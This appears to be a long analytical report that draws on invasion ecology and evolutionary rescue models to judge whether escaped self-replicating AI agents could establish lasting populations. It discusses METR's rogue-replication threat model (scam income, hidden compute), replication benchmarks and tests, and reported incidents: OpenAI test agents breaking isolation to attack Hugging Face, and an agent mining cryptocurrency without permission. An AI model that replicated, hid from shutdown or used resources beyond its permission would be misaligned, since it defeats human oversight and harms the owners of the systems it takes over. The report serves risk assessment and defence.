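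Wolf, Garland and Griffith accounted for habitat quality, and the number of animals released still mattered. But 64% of the people who rated the habitat relied on their opinion alone, and someone who has watched a population thrive may well remember the habitat as excellent. With such unreliable ratings, the analysis could have attributed some of the habitat's effect to the number released. On the other hand, managers sometimes keep adding animals to a struggling population, which makes larger releases look less effective than they are. Experiments on other organisms make it likely that releasing more animals helps, but the size of the effect in reintroductions is uncertain.

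*Establishment of an endangered species on a private nature refuge* compares two Australian reintroductions of the bridled nailtail wallaby. The population at Avocet was a tenth the size of the one at Idalia. Small releases are a likely cause, but so are predators, drought and animals in poor health, and comparing two sites can't separate their effects.

A release with only a few adults can rescue a population. On Utklippan in southern Sweden, observers in the late 1980s could find only a few female green toads and no males. In 1994 conservationists brought in ten adult males and 100 yearlings. The toads were breeding by 1997, and there were 356 adults in 2003 and an estimated 1,500 or more in 2017. After a crash, a census found 550 in 2025.

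Translocations of the same species elsewhere in the region have repeatedly failed. People are thought to have moved toads to 18 localities, some of which already had breeding populations. *Genomic insights into fragmentation and translocation in European green toads* reports that only two new populations formed, one of which counts as a success so far.

### Care after release

In a soft release, staff hold animals in a pen at the site or feed them there for a while, rather than just letting them go (a hard release). Soft releases can stop animals from wandering off, which is one of the main reasons releases of amphibians and reptiles fail. In *Multidisciplinary monitoring and stakeholder engagement support large carnivore restoration in human‐dominated landscape*, a study of 22 lynx moved to the Dinaric Mountains and the Alps, soft release made lynx three times less likely to disperse.

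The benefit of soft release is hard to see in data from many projects. Morris and colleagues found success rates of 80% for soft releases and 75% for hard ones, but populations grew faster after hard releases. In Wolf, Garland and Griffith's data, bighorn sheep did better when staff did not give them food or water. Managers may reserve pens and feeding for animals they already expect to struggle, which would hide a real benefit.

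Predator control has a clearer rationale, because it removes a continuing cause of death. Fischer and Lindenmayer found that reintroductions did better where the original cause of decline was gone, although their results on predator control were mixed. Introduced predators are probably a major reason translocations fail more often in Australia and New Zealand than in Europe or North America. According to Predator Free NZ, many early transfers of kiwi between sites on the New Zealand mainland failed. But where predators can return, a population may last only as long as trapping continues.

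Releasing even a tiny group can help if the species already lives at the site. Between 1998 and 2016, conservationists released 54 red-cockaded woodpeckers at Avon Park in Florida, in 11 groups of one to ten birds. *Translocations contribute to population rescue in an imperiled woodpecker* reports that 38 of them settled and produced 142 offspring detected in later counts. Of the 65 breeding pairs that included a newcomer, 61 also included a bird hatched locally, so even a woodpecker released alone could find a mate, which it could not have done in an empty forest.

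## When can evolution save a failing population?

Evolution can save a shrinking population if the population is large, shrinks slowly, and contains or soon produces individuals that can thrive in the new conditions. A small group of founders in a hostile place usually meets none of these conditions. The earlier result that no number of founders is enough if they leave fewer than one offspring each on average holds only if they can't adapt. If they can, a larger release has a better chance of establishing a population.

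Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a failing population recovers because individuals with useful inherited traits leave more offspring than the rest. *Evolutionary Rescue* (Bell, 2017) distinguishes this from two other ways to avoid extinction: newcomers may top up the population, or individuals may adjust to new conditions within their lifetimes.

### A race against decline

In 1995, Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt modelled how long a shrinking population takes to fall to a critical density and how long natural selection takes to adapt it to new conditions. If the population reaches the critical density before it adapts, chance variation in births and deaths will probably wipe it out. *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation* (Orr and Unckless, 2008) gives 10 to 100 individuals as an example of that density.

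Suppose a new poison reaches a population of 1,000 insects, of which ten are resistant. Each generation, the number of ordinary insects falls by 10% and the number of resistant ones grows by 10%. The total falls to about 177 after 23 generations, when half of the insects are resistant, and then rises again, forming a U-shaped curve. A population of 100 with one resistant insect follows the same curve at a tenth of the height, so it falls to about 18 insects and could easily die out by chance.

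Extra founders only slightly delay the decline of a population that can't replace itself. *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue* reports that Gomulkiewicz and Holt found rescue most likely in large, genetically diverse populations that were not too badly suited to the new conditions.

The curve is an average, though, and assumes that the single resistant insect among 100 will leave descendants, when it might well die before it breeds. Orr and Unckless therefore dropped the critical density and calculated the probability that at least one line of well-adapted individuals survives.

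### Rescue by new mutations

In their model, a population starts with N₀ ordinary individuals and shrinks by a fraction r each generation. Each individual has a chance u of carrying a new mutation that raises its growth by s, so mutants multiply by about 1 + s − r. The mutation can rescue the population only if s is greater than r. Otherwise the mutants decline too, just more slowly. A useful mutation can still disappear by chance while it is rare, and its chance of surviving this stage is about 2(s − r). The chance that a new mutation rescues the population is then:

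P = 1 − exp[−2N₀u(s − r)/r]

The term N₀/r is the total number of individuals that live before the population dies out. For 1,000 founders and a decline of 10% a generation, this is 1,000 + 900 + 810 and so on, or 10,000 in total. If one individual in 10,000 carries a rescuing mutation, we can expect one mutant. If that mutation has a 10% chance of surviving while it is still rare, the chance of rescue is about 10%. With 10,000 founders, we can expect ten mutants, and the chance of rescue is about 63%.

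The table keeps the mutation rate at one in 10,000 and the benefit s at 0.15, and varies how fast the population shrinks.

| Decline per generation | Chance that a mutant's line survives | Rescue with 1,000 founders | Rescue with 10,000 founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 33% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 63% |
| 14% | 2% | 1% | 13% |
| 15% or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A faster decline reduces the chance of rescue in two ways. Fewer mutants appear, because fewer individuals live before the population dies out, and each mutant's line is less likely to survive. In the last row, even the mutants fail to replace themselves, so extra founders again don't help.

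Most rescues begin early, while the population is still large enough to produce many mutants. If the population shrinks by 10% a generation, half of all successful mutations arise within the first seven generations. Keeping the last few dozen individuals alive slightly longer therefore adds little to the chance of a new mutation.

The formula covers single mutations with large effects, so it suits microbes and insecticide resistance better than traits that depend on many genes. It also ignores crowding. When Orr and Unckless included it in simulations, rescue became less likely, because crowding slowed the mutants' growth just when most of them appeared. The formula also assumes that useful changes arise at random, which may not be true of AI agents.

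### Rescue by variants already present

Some founders may already carry a useful variant, so a population may not have to wait for a mutation. If a fraction p₀ of the population carries it, the expected number of carriers is N₀p₀, and the chance of rescue is about 1 − exp[−2N₀p₀(s − r)]. If each carrier's line has a 10% chance of surviving, a population needs about 30 carriers for a 95% chance of rescue.

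Orr and Unckless (2014) show in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* that existing variants are more likely than new mutations to rescue a population when p₀ is greater than u/r. In the example with 1,000 founders, u/r is one in 1,000, so existing variants are the likelier source of rescue if more than one founder carries the variant.

How many carriers there are depends on what the variant did before conditions changed. If it was harmful, selection kept it rare. Let s_d be the disadvantage it caused. Allowing for chance differences in how common the variant is, Orr and Unckless obtain:

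P = 1 − [(s − r + s_d)/s_d]^(−2N₀u)

They apply their formulas to a population of 10,000 that shrinks by 1% a generation, where the helpful variant gives a 3% benefit and arises at a mutation rate of one in a million. New mutations rescue the population 4% of the time. A variant already present rescues it 2% of the time if it used to cause a 1% disadvantage, and 11% of the time if it used to make no difference. Rescue is most likely in the last case because a harmless variant can become fairly common by chance.

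*Surviving environmental change* adds random changes in how common each variant is to this model, and finds that a larger population is not always safer. Selection removes a slightly harmful variant more reliably from a large population, so a large population can be less likely to contain the variant when it becomes useful.

Existing variation is especially important for introduced animals and plants. Bell concludes that it is probably the only basis for rescue in small populations of long-lived, sexually reproducing species. The rule of thumb for how much variation founders carry gives little weight to rare variants. If a useful variant makes up 1% of the gene copies in the source population, ten founders, each with two copies of the gene, have an 18% chance of including it, while a hundred have an 87% chance. A larger release can therefore help even if the extra animals don't protect the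 population from bad luck.

### Yeast in salt and beetles on corn

In 2009 Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez tested the theory on hundreds of yeast populations. They varied population size, estimated how common resistant cells were, and then exposed the yeast to salt concentrations that would normally kill it. Some populations recovered within 25 generations, but only if they had started above a fairly clear threshold size.

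This threshold differs from the one in an Allee effect because the yeast did not need other cells around them to grow. A population had to be large enough to include resistant cells and to keep them from dying out by chance. If one cell in 100,000 is resistant, a population of 10,000 cells has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, while a population of a million almost certainly does. The chance of survival rises so steeply between those sizes that it can look like a threshold, although no specific number of cells is required.

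In a later yeast experiment that Bell describes, every population started out genetically uniform, so only new mutations could help. Larger populations produced a greater number of useful mutations, and mutations with larger effects.

In an experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* and the antibiotic rifampicin, very few populations survived a sudden high dose, but most survived when the dose rose slowly. Under the slow increase, resistance usually took two or more mutations. The first protected the bacteria against mild doses, which kept them alive long enough for another to appear. Introduced animals rarely experience such a gradual change. A frog that escapes from a crate in a colder country meets the whole change in climate at once.

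Flour beetles show that variation matters in animals too. Populations founded from a single strain dwindled and died out when they had to eat corn instead of wheat. Those founded from several strains often declined and then recovered. The more diverse they were, the more often they recovered and the larger they became. The strains could also interbreed, which gave their offspring new combinations of genes.

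Sex made a similar difference in *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled green alga. In the dark, the algae can survive only by living on acetate instead of light. Lines that had long reproduced asexually almost always died out in the dark, while most populations founded from crosses between different lines survived.

These experiments ran for many generations in simple conditions, and most used microbes in far larger numbers than any shipment of birds. They are good evidence that evolution can rescue a failing population and that larger populations with more genetic variation are more likely to be rescued, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens in released animals.

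### More individuals or more variation?

Newcomers can help a declining population in two ways. *Evolutionary tracking is determined by differential selection on demographic rates* follows Hufbauer and others in distinguishing demographic rescue, in which newcomers increase the number of individuals, from genetic rescue, in which they increase genetic variation. Most newcomers do both at once, so the two effects are hard to tell apart.

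An experiment on similar beetle populations can separate the effect of population size from that of new genetic variation. One treatment adds ten beetles from the same inbred stock, which makes the population larger but brings almost no new variation. The other replaces ten beetles with ten from an unrelated stock, which brings new variation without changing the population's size. If the second treatment prevents more extinctions than the first, genetic variation matters more than numbers in those conditions.

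In the model, adding individuals that already carry the useful mutation can raise the chance of rescue much more than adding ordinary ones. The earlier population of 1,000 shrinks by 10% a generation and has a 10% chance of rescue. Adding 500 ordinary individuals delays extinction by about four generations and raises the chance of rescue to 14%. Adding ten individuals with the mutation raises it to 67%. Adding 10,000 ordinary individuals would raise it as much, because that is how many it takes to produce ten mutants.

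Extra individuals from the same stock still help when a population can already replace itself and the main danger is bad luck.

Several experiments combine the two effects. Bacterial populations that received many immigrants always survived rifampicin, while those that received none often died out, even though the immigrants came from a population that had never been exposed to the antibiotic. The immigrants raised both the number of bacteria and the chance that some were resistant. In yeast populations spread along a salt gradient, rescue was about twice as common when 5% of each population moved each growth cycle as when the populations were isolated.

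A study of insecticide resistance in flour beetles comes closer to isolating the effect of genes. *Conservation through the lens of (mal)adaptation* reports that beetles survived the insecticide better when more migrants came from a population that carried a useful genetic variant. Yet it also calls examples of evolutionary rescue in conservation rare, although genetic rescue of isolated, inbred populations is well documented. Restoring the health of an inbred population is easier than adapting one to a new environment, since almost any unrelated newcomer can reduce inbreeding.

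Immigrants can also hinder adaptation. If maladapted immigrants mate with adapted residents, many of their offspring will be less suited to the place. Gandon, Hochberg and colleagues (2012) note in *What limits the evolutionary emergence of pathogens?* that a sexual population can therefore either stay small and maladapted, because immigrants keep diluting its useful genes, or become so large that the same number of immigrants makes little difference.

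### Chains of infection that die out

The same theory helps explain how an animal disease can become a human one. R₀ is the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If R₀ is below one, every outbreak dies out unless something changes. *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (Antia, Regoes and colleagues, 2003) showed that such outbreaks can still be dangerous, because each new infection gives the pathogen another chance to adapt.

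Suppose a virus repeatedly jumps from rodents to people. One person catches it and infects another, who infects nobody, and the chain ends. After the next jump, the chain might reach five people. If the virus mutates in one of them and its R₀ rises above one, that chain may sustain itself. Otherwise it ends too, and a new chain requires another jump from a rodent.

Gandon and colleagues give a formula for the chance that one introduction leads to an epidemic. If mutations matter only when the virus passes from one person to another, and one mutation is enough, it simplifies to:

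Pₑ ≈ uR₀/(1 − R₀) × (1 − 1/R₀*)

Here u is the probability of a useful mutation at each transmission, and R₀* is the adapted pathogen's R₀. A chain contains an average of 1/(1 − R₀) people, including the first, and therefore an average of R₀/(1 − R₀) transmissions. The last factor is the probability that the adapted pathogen doesn't die out by chance. After n separate introductions, the probability of at least one epidemic is 1 − (1 − Pₑ)ⁿ.

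The table uses a mutation chance of one in 1,000 and an adapted R₀ of 2.

| R₀ at first | Average people per chain | Chance of an epidemic from one introduction | Chance from 100 introductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45% | 36% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.95% | 61% |

Raising R₀ from 0.9 to 0.95, still below one, doubles the length of the average chain and roughly doubles the risk. In the last row, an epidemic is more likely than not to start within a hundred introductions, so a health agency that saw a hundred chains die out would be premature in concluding that the virus can't spread among people.

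Antia and colleagues applied the idea to monkeypox, now called mpox. Smallpox vaccine gives about 85% protection against mpox, so they expected its R₀ to rise as the vaccinated share of the population fell, making the virus more likely to adapt. Mpox began to spread widely between people in 2022. That fits their warning but doesn't confirm the mechanism, because changes in patterns of close contact can also raise R₀.

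An epidemic is far less likely if the virus needs several mutations to cause one. If the intermediate strains spread no better than the original, the chance is roughly proportional to u raised to the number of mutations needed. If u is one in 1,000, each extra mutation then makes an epidemic about a thousand times less likely. The reduction is smaller if the first mutation already helps the virus spread, and larger if it slows the spread.

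Antia and colleagues suggest that their framework also applies to biological invasions, and Gandon and colleagues link it to propagule pressure. Emergence is more likely when each introduction includes more infected individuals and when there are more separate introductions. Gandon and colleagues expect that spreading introductions out helps where conditions vary, while clustering them may help if there is an Allee effect, the same trade-off as in dividing a stock of beetles among sites.

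But an infected person can carry an enormous number of viruses, which may mutate and compete for weeks before the infection ends. A pair of escaped parrots has far less genetic variation, so a hundred failed parrot escapes provide far fewer chances to adapt than a hundred failed chains of infection.

### How often does rescue happen outside the laboratory?

By using pesticides, people have accidentally tested evolutionary rescue many times. Only a few insect species were known to resist insecticides in the mid-1940s, but about 500 were by the mid-1980s. In field trials on powdery mildew, a fungus that attacks cereals, a resistant variant rose from 2% to 58% of the population after three fungicide treatments. These pests have huge populations and breed quickly, and a single mutation is often enough to make them resistant.

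Forest trees have a poor record against introduced diseases, which Bell attributes to their long generations. One introduced fungus wiped out chestnut populations throughout their range, apparently without any of them evolving resistance. By contrast, within 20 generations male crickets in Hawaii evolved altered wings that no longer produced the song a deadly parasitic fly used to find them. Overall, Bell judges that populations under severe stress from human activity fail far more often than they recover.

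*Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, a January 2025 review, explains why direct evidence of evolution saving populations in nature is scarce. To estimate a probability of extinction, researchers must follow many similar populations for many generations. They can't control the weather or food supply, so a population that recovers may have done so because conditions improved, not because it evolved. They may also miss a brief decline, so a rescued population can look as if it was always healthy.

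The same problem arises when an introduced species stays rare for decades and then spreads. The population may have adapted, but a very small number of founders, further arrivals or an Allee threshold could also explain the delay. Researchers can test for adaptation by raising animals from the introduced population and from its source side by side under the new conditions for several generations. If only the introduced line can replace itself there, adaptation probably saved it.

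## Have self-replicating programs and AI agents persisted after release?

Some computer worms have persisted for years. As of December 2026, no self-sustaining population of AI agents is publicly known, although agents have copied themselves in tests and broken out of a test environment.

News reports use "self-replicating AI" for three different achievements: an agent sets up one working copy of itself, its copies set up further copies (chain replication), or a population keeps replacing lost members for months while people try to remove it (persistence). Only persistence corresponds to establishment, since a population can breed for a while without sustaining itself.

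### Few computer viruses became common

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs or onto disks, and early ones spread when people shared those disks. In the early 1990s, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM began tracking infections in a large sample of business computers. By the middle of the decade, fewer than a tenth of the known viruses for DOS, then the main operating system for personal computers, had caused incidents in the sample. Ten viruses caused about two-thirds of the incidents.

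That looks like the tens rule, but it is a share of known viruses, not of released ones. Many known viruses existed only in collections, because their writers had sent them to antivirus researchers and never released them. In this report's terms, people had transported these viruses but not introduced them. But a virus that infected three computers and vanished may never have reached a collection. Suppose researchers know of 1,000 viruses and have seen 100 of them in incidents. If 500 were never released, the rate among released viruses is 20%. If another 500 were released but died out unnoticed, the rate falls back to 10%. An incident is also weak evidence of establishment, since one infected office can produce it.

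Kephart and White explained the failures with an epidemic threshold. Let β be the rate at which an infected computer infects others when nearly all of them are still clean, and δ the rate at which people clean an infected computer. If β is below δ, the virus dies out. If β is above δ and every computer is equally likely to infect every other, the infected share settles at:

1 − δ/β

Above the threshold, a virus that starts on one computer can still die out by chance, with a probability of about δ/β, as the line of a single founder can.

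The model also predicts that if β were twice δ, half of all computers would be infected, but even the most successful viruses stayed rare. Kephart and White attributed this to people sharing disks mostly within small groups, where a virus soon ran out of clean computers to infect.

Later researchers objected to the assumption of equal contact. *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* notes that connections in real networks are very uneven, and derives a threshold for any network. β now means the infection rate along a single link, and a virus can persist when β/δ is greater than 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table recording which computers are linked. If every computer has four neighbours, λ is 4 and the threshold is 0.25. If one central computer is linked to 10,000 others, λ is 100 and the threshold is 0.01. A program that would die out among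 people swapping disks could therefore persist on a network with a few very well-connected machines.

### Why Conficker lasted

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads across a network without anyone passing it on. It appeared in November 2008 and infected Windows computers that lacked security updates. Defenders soon took over the web addresses that infected computers contacted for instructions, a technique called sinkholing. This cut off the worm's operators and let researchers count the infected computers, but it did not remove the worm.

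Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* reported that the Conficker worm infected well over six million computers in April 2010. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), a study of the later clean-up, counted nearly a million infected machines six years after the sinkholing, even though the attackers had abandoned the worm by then.

Conficker had therefore persisted, but it was losing infected computers faster than it infected new ones. If the two counts are comparable, it fell from six million computers to one million in about five years, or by roughly 30% a year. At that rate, a million infected computers would take almost 40 years to fall to one. The worm lasted so long partly because its decline started from such a large number.

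The total number of infected computers doesn't distinguish new infections from old ones that nobody has cleaned. Similarly, a stand of old trees with no seedlings may last for a century without being a self-sustaining population. For a worm, the equivalent of counting seedlings is counting the computers infected in the past month.

Weak cleanup efforts help explain why Conficker lasted. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that the leading centres had made a difference (The Register, 2015). Much of the variation between countries came from broader conditions, such as how developed their computing was and how much unlicensed software people used. The researchers suggest that some internet providers may not have bothered to remove the worm because it had been neutralized and seemed to pose little threat.

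Mirai, which attacked routers and cameras in 2016, is a better example of a program that lasted by replacing lost copies. It ran only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removed it until it was infected again. But people also ran Mirai and improved it. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who co-wrote a study of Mirai, explains that getting it to work on each new type of processor required human work. Mirai's success therefore doesn't show that a program could have lasted as long without human maintenance.

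Conficker and Mirai are famous because they succeeded, and nobody kept a list of every worm that people released. As with escaped birds, the failures are the most likely to be missing from the record. These cases therefore show that software can persist on other people's machines, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

### METR's account of rogue replication

In November 2024 METR, a research organization that tests AI models, described how AI agents might form a large population outside human control. First, a model would get loose, for instance because thieves steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a developer publishes them. The agents would then earn money to run more copies, spread across hidden groups of computers so that the authorities couldn't shut them all down, and eventually do large-scale harm.

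METR found no decisive barrier to this. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market for email scams that trick businesses into sending payments would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also thought that agents could buy processors and hide well enough to make a complete shutdown impractical. If renting one AI processor costs $2 an hour, a hundred million dollars would keep about 5,700 running for a year.

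In ecological terms, this is an estimate of how large a population the environment could support. Even where there is enough food for 10,000 deer, the first ten to arrive may die out. An agent with one rented computer and no income has to pay its next bill before it can take a share of any market, and it would compete with experienced human criminals. METR's figures make a large population plausible once agents are established, but they are little help in estimating the chance that a few escaped agents would become established.

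In 2024, METR nevertheless gave this threat lower priority than others. It was unclear how much harm rogue agents would add to the harm people could do with the same models, and other dangers, such as AI greatly speeding up AI research, might arrive as early or earlier. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) listed automation of AI research, monitoring of AI behaviour and the overall risk of losing control of AI among its main areas of work. The 2024 decision set METR's priorities and predates the models and incidents of 2026, so it is not a current estimate of whether agents would persist.

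### Tests of separate abilities

*RepliBench*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, breaks self-replication into parts that can be tested safely. It sets 20 types of task covering four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, getting money or computing power, setting up a copy on a new computer, and keeping access to that computer while avoiding human control.

The best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task types, but only on nine when AISI used the hardest versions. The score counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts has a 52% chance of solving a task by this measure. A model can therefore score above 50% on tasks it can do only occasionally. Reliability matters outside a test, because a failed first attempt could expose the agent before it can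 try again.

Models did well at tasks such as ordering computing power through a provider's website. They failed completely at the identity checks financial services use, though AISI expected better image generators to change that soon. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

Scores have risen fast. AISI later reported results on 11 of the 20 task types. The best model of early 2023 succeeded at these less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Both models were still weakest at setting up copies and keeping access, the abilities that matter most for persistence.

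An agent's chance of replicating can differ from the 60% average on the separate tasks. If an agent had to complete four independent steps and had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. Retries would raise that figure, and getting caught at any step would lower it. AISI claims only that a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate, and that success at all of them doesn't guarantee that it can.

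Persistence is especially hard to measure in a short test. An agent with a 99% chance of keeping its access each day would almost always pass a one-day test, but would have only a 16% chance of keeping that access for 180 days. A population of such agents could last for months only by regularly setting up new ones, and a test of one agent on one computer can't show whether the population would do this.

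The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, judged that a loss of control would require AI systems to combine several abilities over long periods in the real world, and that this was "beyond current systems". Its chart of replication tasks shows results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were already old by then. The judgement also predates the more capable models of mid-2026, so it can't be assumed to hold for them. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described the replication studies as evidence about particular abilities, not about a full loss of control. But it cited the February report for its claim that current abilities are insufficient, so it doesn't independently support that judgement.

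### How easy were the tests?

The best-known early claim of self-replication came from Fudan University in December 2024. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that one model made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials and another did so in nine of ten. With so few trials, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81% for the first model and from 55% to almost 100% for the second. The researchers had told the models to replicate and given them the tools to do it. Nobody was trying to stop them, and the copies did not have to obtain the resources to keep running.

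In 2026 Palisade Research demonstrated chain replication in test networks, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Palisade also projected how fast such copies might multiply, but stressed that the projection was an upper limit because it assumed an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the test.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved in the research, compared many such test environments to "soft jelly". He argues in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that the results could look much less alarming with even moderate monitoring. A model's weights can take up 100 gigabytes, and sending that much data through a company's network for every new copy would attract attention.

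Smaller models would be easier to hide. Zhou and Freeman (2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*) reported in October that small models might be only months from replicating on cheap household devices. They expected a population of these models to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. But they also expected it to grow slowly, with a doubling time of days. If it doubled every four days, removing about 16% of the copies each day would stop its growth.

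The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* described the forecast as autonomous replication by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman were slightly more cautious, expecting that by then small models would match what larger ones could already do in simplified tests, and that small models might replicate soon afterwards.

Bailey told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to appear, but he was not persuaded that this study had shown one, because the network was emulated and its security hole was trivial. He also objected to the word "self-replicating", because the test split a model across devices instead of putting a full copy on each. Another specialist, Chris Canal, broadly accepted the forecast but would have guessed the summer of 2027.

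The critics are right that success in an easy test is weak evidence of success against good defences. A tropical plant that seeds itself in a heated greenhouse may still die in the garden. But much of the internet is poorly defended, as Conficker and Mirai showed, so weak targets can be realistic. The larger omission is that the tests did not include defenders removing the copies. To test for establishment, researchers would have to let defenders find and remove copies over many rounds, then check whether any were left.

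### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

The largest known incident involved agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, which draws on OpenAI's account and an outside investigation, reports that 1,206 agents exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected it on 19 July.

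OpenAI started those 700 agents itself, and the group grew because agents that were already running joined it, not because one escaped agent copied itself. Crawley and Tanaka count such recruitment as an addition to a population, which is reasonable because a recruit can do as much as a new copy. But recruitment can continue only while somebody keeps starting agents, just as some budgerigar populations depend on new escapes from cages.

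The incident was a serious containment failure, because agents got out of a closed environment and nobody noticed for more than a week after the attack began. It is much weaker evidence of persistence, because the attack lasted about three days and the agents relied on computers that OpenAI controlled. An established agent population would have survived the end of the test that produced it, but no group of these agents is known to have kept running elsewhere after OpenAI stepped in.

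### Is any self-sustaining population known?

No population of self-replicating AI agents is known to have persisted after release. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying it has found no evidence yet that models try to replicate spontaneously. In May 2026, O'Reilly knew of nobody who had used a locally run language model to spread copies in the wild. At the end of October, Engadget's experts were still discussing self-replicating models as a future threat.

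Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a related case in which, according to researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, an experimental agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining is a way of getting resources, but it involves no copying. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* described criminal software that finds and attacks security flaws by itself. People had set it up and chosen what to use it for, and the article doesn't describe a self-sustaining population.

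The same article gives a rough idea of how long stolen computing power lasts. Criminals who took over companies' cloud and AI accounts ran up bills of more than $100,000 a day, and the worst losses reached $1 million before the companies regained control. If both figures describe the same thefts, those thefts lasted at most ten days. A rogue AI population living on stolen accounts at that scale would need new ones every week or so. Smaller thefts might go unnoticed for much longer, so a population could last at least a while by staying small.

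How much the lack of a known case proves depends on how hard anyone has looked. Anthropic ran one large search after finding that its models had reached real systems during security tests. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then used its Claude model to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Searching transcripts is better than waiting for victims to complain, because it covers runs whether or not anything came of them. But this was not a search for replication, and it couldn't find agents running on somebody else's computers.

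The main worry with records of bird introductions is that failures are missing, but for AI agents successes could be missing too, because an agent that avoids detection is more likely to last. A small population might therefore exist undetected, although it would become harder to miss if it kept growing.

The number of attempts is also unknown. If five groups of agents had escaped and all had died out, the chance of establishment per escape could still be as high as 45%. After 50 independent failures, the upper limit would be about 6%. For agents that can run without human help, the number of escapes so far may be closer to zero than to five, so the absence of established populations is only weak evidence that such agents can't establish.

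## Would more copies help an escaped AI population persist?

More copies would protect an escaped population of AI agents against bad luck, and could help much more if the agents work together. They wouldn't save a population that always loses agents faster than it adds them, or one that defenders can remove all at once. Nobody has observed an escaped AI population, so these conclusions come from models and from parallels with living things.

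### Agents that work alone

Crawley and Tanaka model a population of N agents. In each interval of time, every agent tries once to set up more agents, for example by breaking into a computer. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ agents on average. Over the same interval, the population loses a fraction μ of its members. The expected change is:

κqN − μN = N(κq − μ)

The population grows on average if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller, regardless of how many agents there are. Suppose each agent makes one attempt, 10% of attempts succeed and add one agent each, and the population loses 20% of its members over the same period. A hundred agents would gain 10 and lose 20, while a thousand would gain 100 and lose 200, so both populations would shrink by 10%. Similarly, animals that can't replace themselves die out no matter how many are released.

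In this model, N includes only members that are running and able to help add others, so copied weights on a disk don't count. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one member if they act as a single system. This makes N hard to count, because a report of "a thousand escaped agents" could describe a thousand members or only one.

### How collaboration creates a threshold

Now suppose all N agents work on one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ agents for every existing one. The population then grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. If p(N) rises with N, a large group can grow when a small one can't.

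To work out how fast p(N) rises, they treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra level of search solves a fixed fraction of the cases that were still failing, but it also multiplies the number of paths to check. Extra work therefore helps less and less. If the useful work is proportional to the number of agents, then:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

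Here p_ref is the success rate of a group of N_ref agents, and β measures how much the agents gain from collaborating. Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to p_crit and solving for N gives the threshold:

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

This is a strong Allee effect. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. The ratio in brackets is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. Raised to the power 1/0.035, it is about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a threshold of about 463 agents. The table shows the approach to that threshold if κ is 1 and μ is 0.2.

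| Agents | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Average change per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −10% |
| 160 | 17% | −3% |
| 463 | 20% | None |
| 1,600 | 23% | +3% |
| 10,000 | 28% | +8% |

A laboratory that tested only 16 of these agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that any number of them was safe. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16. They do not claim that current systems are near a threshold. They chose the values that produce the 463 as an illustration.

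They recommend that laboratories increase group sizes gradually in controlled settings and measure how success changes. With a β this small, going from 16 agents to 32 raises the success rate only from 10% to about 12%, so a laboratory would need about 3,300 attempts at each size for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### How far the threshold moves

Small changes in the inputs move the threshold a long way.

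| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| β doubled to 0.07 | 86 |
| β halved to 0.0175 | 13,400 |
| Losses cut by a quarter (p_crit = 0.15) | 82 |
| Losses raised by half (p_crit = 0.30) | 21,000 |

The last row is encouraging for defenders because removing 30% of the agents in each interval instead of 20% makes the threshold about 45 times as high. If μ is at least as large as κ, there is no threshold, because even certain success would not replace the losses.

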